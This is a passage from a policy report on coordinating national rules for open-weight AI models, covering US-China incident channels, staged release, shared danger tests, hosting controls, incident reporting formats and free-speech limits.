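Past experience with crisis lines is mixed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the maritime safety talks the two militaries have held since 1998. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024.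 Such contacts can survive long rivalries, but either side can break them off to make a political point.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes to reduce that risk by putting civilian agencies in charge and handling hostile acts by states outside the channel. This suits open models, since most people who misuse them will not work for a government. But officials may not know for weeks whether an attacker works for one, and would have to decide whether to use the channel before then.

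The agencies also need people who can act on a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, or the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". If the warning concerned an open model, a Chinese official might have to decide within hours whether to ask ModelScope to take down a file.

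The table compares the four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Main producers of open models | Testing | Sensitive information | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | United States and France, but not China | Three joint tests or more | Easier among close allies than across the network | Indirect, mainly through the EU's AI Office |
| ISO/IEC committee | United States, China and France | Can standardise methods but not test models | None | Only if a law or customer requires a standard |
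| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, but not the United States or France | None known | Unlikely to include American findings | No known power, but members are customers |
| US-China dialogue and channel | United States and China | Possible exchange of methods | Incident alerts planned | None agreed, though a warning could prompt either government to act |

### Rival blocs and technical contact

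Some observers expect these bodies to divide the world further. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, a commentary from a Washington think tank with Chinese funding, contrasts two approaches. The United States starts from security and shares its best technology with countries it trusts, while China starts from development and wants technology to spread widely. Zhang warns that these approaches could harden into competing systems of governance. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) also describes "two divergent paths", one built on open source and the other on export controls.

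This contrast oversimplifies the differences over open models. American law lets developers publish weights without a licence, and China has proposed requiring one, even if officials would grant it automatically. The blocs also differ in purpose. Zweifel-Keegan sees the Shanghai organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories, but that group deals mainly with supply chains for chips and minerals. Neither group has set rules for publishing weights that would conflict with the other's.

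Countries can also join more than one bloc. Kazakhstan helped found the Shanghai organisation a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica. Zhang expects most developing countries to want this freedom, because they care more about affordable tools than about choosing a side. Blocs would do more harm if each began to accept only its own safety tests. A developer in Kazakhstan would then have to test the same model twice, and if the results differed, officials could not tell whether the test methods or politics were the reason.

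The case for narrow technical contact is that experts can agree on a measurement even when their governments agree on little else. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents between their navies, and their officers met every year through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

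Open models are well suited to such a start. CAISI and CAICT could both download OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, run the same public hacking tasks and compare scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret test or get access to the other country's companies. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, they could look for the cause in the software, the settings or the number of attempts.

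Politics would affect even this exercise. American officials have used test results to warn people away from Chinese models, and after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent called some of those models "dangerous" and said the American lead was the best defence against them. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at a Beijing university, also complains about the dialogue, saying that without a clear public agenda from one side, the United States has shaped much of the discussion. Chinese testers would have little reason to help produce a score if they expected American officials to use it against Chinese companies.

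## Proposals for making national rules compatible

Governments can make their rules on open models more compatible without trusting each other's motives or passing the same laws. A common form for reporting attacks requires little agreement between them, while a shared limit on what developers may publish requires a great deal.

### Four degrees of compatibility

Suppose several countries worry about models that can break into computer networks. They could make their rules compatible in four ways:

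- With identical rules, every country requires the same test, sets the same pass mark and attaches the same consequence to failure. The EU AI Act does roughly this for 27 countries.
- With common minimum rules, every country forbids publication above an agreed level of danger, and any of them may be stricter.
- With mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts test results from the others. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, so American inspectors can rely on a European visit.
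- With interoperability, countries keep different rules and tests but use the same terms and data formats. They might count training compute in the same way and identify each model file by the same digital fingerprint.

Only identical rules or a common set of minimum rules would bind the most lenient country. Mutual recognition mainly saves developers from repeating tests, and it can reduce safety if one country's testers are careless, because other countries then rely on their faulty results.

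Common minimum rules let countries experiment with stricter ones, which addresses part of the case against harmonisation. But no existing agreement sets a minimum for open models. Export-control agreements may come closest, though SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, considers it open to interpretation whether multilateral export-control standards apply to AI models.

### Release in stages

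Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's tested abilities should determine how widely its developer releases it. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Government testing institutes and specialists in fields such as biology set danger thresholds and document the test methods.
2. The developer tests the model before release and presents evidence that publication would be safe enough.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, anyone can download it.
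4. If it exceeds them but would be useful to science, only vetted researchers can download it. Others can experiment in a "sandbox", where they use the model without getting the weights.
5. If no form of release is safe, the developer keeps the weights private.

The vetted downloads would resemble those of UK Biobank, which gives health data to approved researchers. But a single leak can make a model public permanently, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta began releasing it to approved researchers.

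People who disagree about much else support staged release. Bateman and colleagues, who held a wide range of views on open models, agreed in 2024 that some "precautionary friction" was prudent for a small number of them. In November 2026, staff of the Chinese developer Z.ai and of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published a similar scheme. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) would allow full release for models in a green zone and only staged or restricted release for those in a yellow zone, with duties for hosting platforms as well as developers. It proposes lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still restrict access after a misjudgement.

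The framework is only advice, and Webster finds that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. Staged release would also need common minimum rules, because if only some countries required it, a developer elsewhere could publish an equally dangerous model immediately.

A serious objection to withholding a model is that it may delay defenders more than attackers. A well-funded criminal group can steal a model, distil it or find a foreign substitute, while a small hospital probably can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats each group's wait for a substitute as random. Its baseline assumes, without measuring, an average wait of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Withholding the model gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

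Withholding a model still stops opportunists who have no other way to get one, so immediate release isn't necessarily better. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and found that each was best under some assumptions.

One of the four gives selected defenders the model first and publishes it later. This creates a real head start only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's assumptions, the chance of that is:

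μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the window's length in years. Suppose defenders need an average of three months (μ = 4) and attackers an average of 1.05 years (λ = 0.95). A window of 11 days, the time between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights, would give defenders an 11% chance of a head start. A 30-day window would give them a 27% chance, and a six-month window 74%. If attackers needed four months on average, even the six-month window would give defenders a 55% chance.

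A useful delay may therefore have to last months, which developers would resist. *Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street, warns that tiered access and export controls drive users to Chinese models. It cites the June order against Anthropic, which took two models offline worldwide for 18 days. The warning applies less to a minimum rule that also binds Chinese developers.

### Shared tests for a few dangers

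Countries that cannot agree on general safety rules might still agree to test for a few dangers that threaten all of them. MacCarthy suggests that the United States and China work together on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. He thinks such cooperation can last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", and notes that the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

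Before anyone can write the tests, specialists have to describe realistic threats, such as a novice trying to grow a particular virus. Özcan and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews new technology that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. Testing institutes would work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies to turn these descriptions into tests. They would keep the dangerous details secret and share guidance based on the results.

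Under mutual recognition, an institute in the developer's country could run these tests before release, with the model's safeguards removed, and institutes abroad would accept the result. If governments also agreed that any model that failed must stay private, they would have a common minimum rule.

The tests also need to be hard enough to distinguish between models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek and Moonshot models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of estimated human expert performance. Almost every strong model would soon reach a threshold set near expert level on that test, so the threshold would do little to help officials decide which model to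 worry about most.

Export law could also make biological tests hard to share. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that American rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of them. Some of these rules control technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, so an American institute might need a licence to send detailed test questions to a foreign one.

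A government may doubt a reassuring result from a rival's institute, but the institute has a reason to be careful if it expects foreign testers to repeat its work once the model's weights are public.

Hedlin worries that China might see American-proposed standards for open models as an attempt to hold back its industry if the United States had no open models capable enough to fall under them. Hedlin wants Washington to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, payable only when they deliver open models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. The two governments' commitments would then be easier to compare. The plan would also put more powerful open models into circulation, so it would improve safety only if the criteria were strict.

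### Controls on hosting and cloud companies

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, "but only at the right chokepoints". MacCarthy would enforce his ban on failed models through two such chokepoints, hosting platforms and cloud companies.

An agency could start by sending companies the digital fingerprint of a banned model's file. Platforms would delete the file and block new uploads. Cloud companies would stop offering the model and check customers who rent enough chips to run it. If other governments recognised the agency's finding, they could give their own companies the same order. MacCarthy would also require every model sold in the United States to follow American safety rules, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

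Platforms that host open models are not ready to enforce shared rules. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face or ModelScope. Hugging Face scans each upload for malware and leaked passwords, but the scans do not measure what a model can do. Its verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but not the safety of its models.

Removing known files is difficult too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users saved more than 5,000 models for making sexual deepfakes and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. The uploads broke the platform's rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Matching files by fingerprint would find only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

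Cloud controls work best for the largest models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced computing. But a cloud company often cannot see what runs on a rented server, and customers with confidential data would object if it looked.

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that regulators are targeting the wrong thing. Because weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already spread around the world, Stout says, companies that sell access to models should police misuse instead. These companies can see accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests. This works well against distillation, but nobody can see the requests of a criminal who runs a private copy. Stout also finds that the available American legal tools mostly target transactions and services.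 Hosting a file and renting out a server are both services, so the finding partly supports MacCarthy.

An order must also be one that a company can carry out. Deleting one file from a website is much easier than checking every user's nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do to obey the June order without a shutdown.

### A common format for incident reports

Reports of AI incidents are hard to combine because the people who collect them ask for different information. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases, which used different fields and held 905 and 657 reports in May 2024. Anyone could submit a report to either database, but nobody had an incentive to do so.

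Official incident reporting also has gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose models in eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. None of the twenty had a body assigned to combine the reports, so no one would be responsible for identifying a failure that showed up only across several models.

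The database comparison recommends a standard format, and Özcan and colleagues want national systems that can exchange data, as the OECD's common reporting framework is meant to allow. For open models, reporting would have to start with the victim or the security company that investigates the attack, because the developer may not know about it. They would report to a national agency, which would remove confidential details and forward the rest to its counterparts abroad.

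*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that existing incident report forms share some elements, such as a timeline, technical details, the type of harm and its severity. A form for open models would also need the model file's fingerprint if investigators have it, the suspected original model, any known changes and where the model ran. Countries would only need to make their forms interoperable, and could keep their own deadlines and penalties.

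Victims often can't identify the attacker's model, so an incident report form that required them to name one would produce guesses. A better form would let them write "unknown", state how confident they are and add to the report later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* makes a similar suggestion for the number of people harmed, which is also hard to know at first. If police later seized an attacker's server, they could match the model on it to earlier reports from several countries.

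### Defences that work whatever developers release

Governments can also prepare for attacks without agreeing on who may publish which models. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations recommend that national security agencies set up teams for AI incidents, rehearse responses to attacks on critical infrastructure and run exercises with other countries. In an article for Transformer, they also call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

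Open models can help with defence. Stout doubts that a $200-a-month subscription to a closed model can protect billions of devices. Stout also notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the cyber-defence systems from one of its competitions as open source. Local models could check emails for phishing or read a small company's security logs.

Most of these measures need little more than interoperability, so that countries can understand each other's warnings. But DNA screening needs a common minimum rule, just as open releases do, because a criminal whom one supplier turns away can order from a supplier abroad that does not screen.

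Defences are expensive and still largely unproven against AI-related threats, but they also protect against stolen weights and criminals who use no AI.

Developers might also build defences into the weights. Researchers have tried encrypting parts of a model, erasing dangerous knowledge and making safeguards harder to remove. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but immature. Hedlin suggests that the United States share the best of them with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

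### Free speech in American law

The US Constitution may limit which of these proposals the US government can accept. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a judge and carry the burden of proof. A similar rule for model weights might give an agency a fixed number of days for testing, then require the agency to allow the release or persuade a court to stop it.

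U.S. restrictions on foreign models might still face First Amendment objections. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from abroad. If model weights are speech, an American who wants to download a Chinese model could make a similar argument.

Ordinary statutes also limit the government. Stout notes that the main law on economic emergencies exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) thinks that Congress has restricted only the government's own purchases of Chinese models because a ban on downloads may be unlawful.

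Incident reports, voluntary tests and better defences raise fewer of these difficulties than requiring a licence to publish a model. An international agreement could also specify the required result and let each country choose how to achieve it. China might then refuse an export licence for a model that failed the agreed test, while the United States would have to ask a judge to block publication.

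### Countries that depend on open models

A rule that makes sense for the United States and China could leave poorer countries without new versions of the cheap models they rely on. Sharma notes that developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have built on a mix of American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

Local control also has limits. In 2025, Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day, amid American pressure.

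Vetted access could worsen the inequality if the people who check credentials know Stanford but not a university in Lusaka. A staged-release agreement would be fairer if it recognised institutions in poorer countries, gave those countries a say in the thresholds and set an end date for each delay. A ministry could easily wait three months for a better translation model, but losing access to every future model would do it serious harm.

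Sharma wants the United States to offer good open models together with affordable computing power and financing. Poorer countries might be more willing to accept common tests in return. They also have good reason to want protection. According to the study of twenty jurisdictions, failures are hardest to absorb in those with the weakest systems for reporting them.

### A dangerous model published yesterday

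Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model the size of Kimi K3. The next day, Japanese testers find that a version without safeguards can take over a common type of water pump controller. The table shows what each proposal would allow if governments had already implemented it.

| Proposal | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer can stop a wider release if only vetted users have the weights, but can do nothing about weights already public | The developer can hold back related models | Governments can tighten thresholds for later models |
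| Shared tests | Japan sends its result to partners, who begin to repeat the test | Partners confirm or reject the finding | Institutes add the missed danger to the common test |
| Hosting and cloud controls | Platforms in cooperating countries delete the file | Platforms look for altered copies, and cloud companies stop offering the model | Platforms remove new uploads, but private copies remain |
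| Common incident format | Japan sends an alert with the file's fingerprint | Water companies abroad report suspected attacks in the same form | Analysts correct early reports and look for patterns |
| Investment in defences | Water companies disconnect exposed pumps from the internet | The manufacturer issues a fix | Companies install the fix and check that it works |

Platforms would have to act quickly to keep the file from determined attackers. At one gigabit per second, K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download, so anyone with that connection speed could have had a copy by Monday night. Deleting the file on Tuesday would still stop many people who had not yet thought of misusing it.

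Hugging Face could remove the file voluntarily on the first day. An American order to remove it might take longer and end up in court. ModelScope would probably wait for Beijing. Beijing would be more likely to act if its own institute had helped design the test and could repeat it that afternoon. Without such an arrangement, Japan would have to contact Beijing directly or ask Washington to use the new US-China channel.

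Japan would also have to decide how much to reveal. If it told every water company exactly what the model could do, the details might reach attackers before the manufacturer had a fix. It could instead tell the manufacturer everything and tell the water companies only which pumps to disconnect. Some small companies would miss the warning or lack the staff to act on it, and a month later their pumps would still be vulnerable to anyone who had kept a copy of the model.
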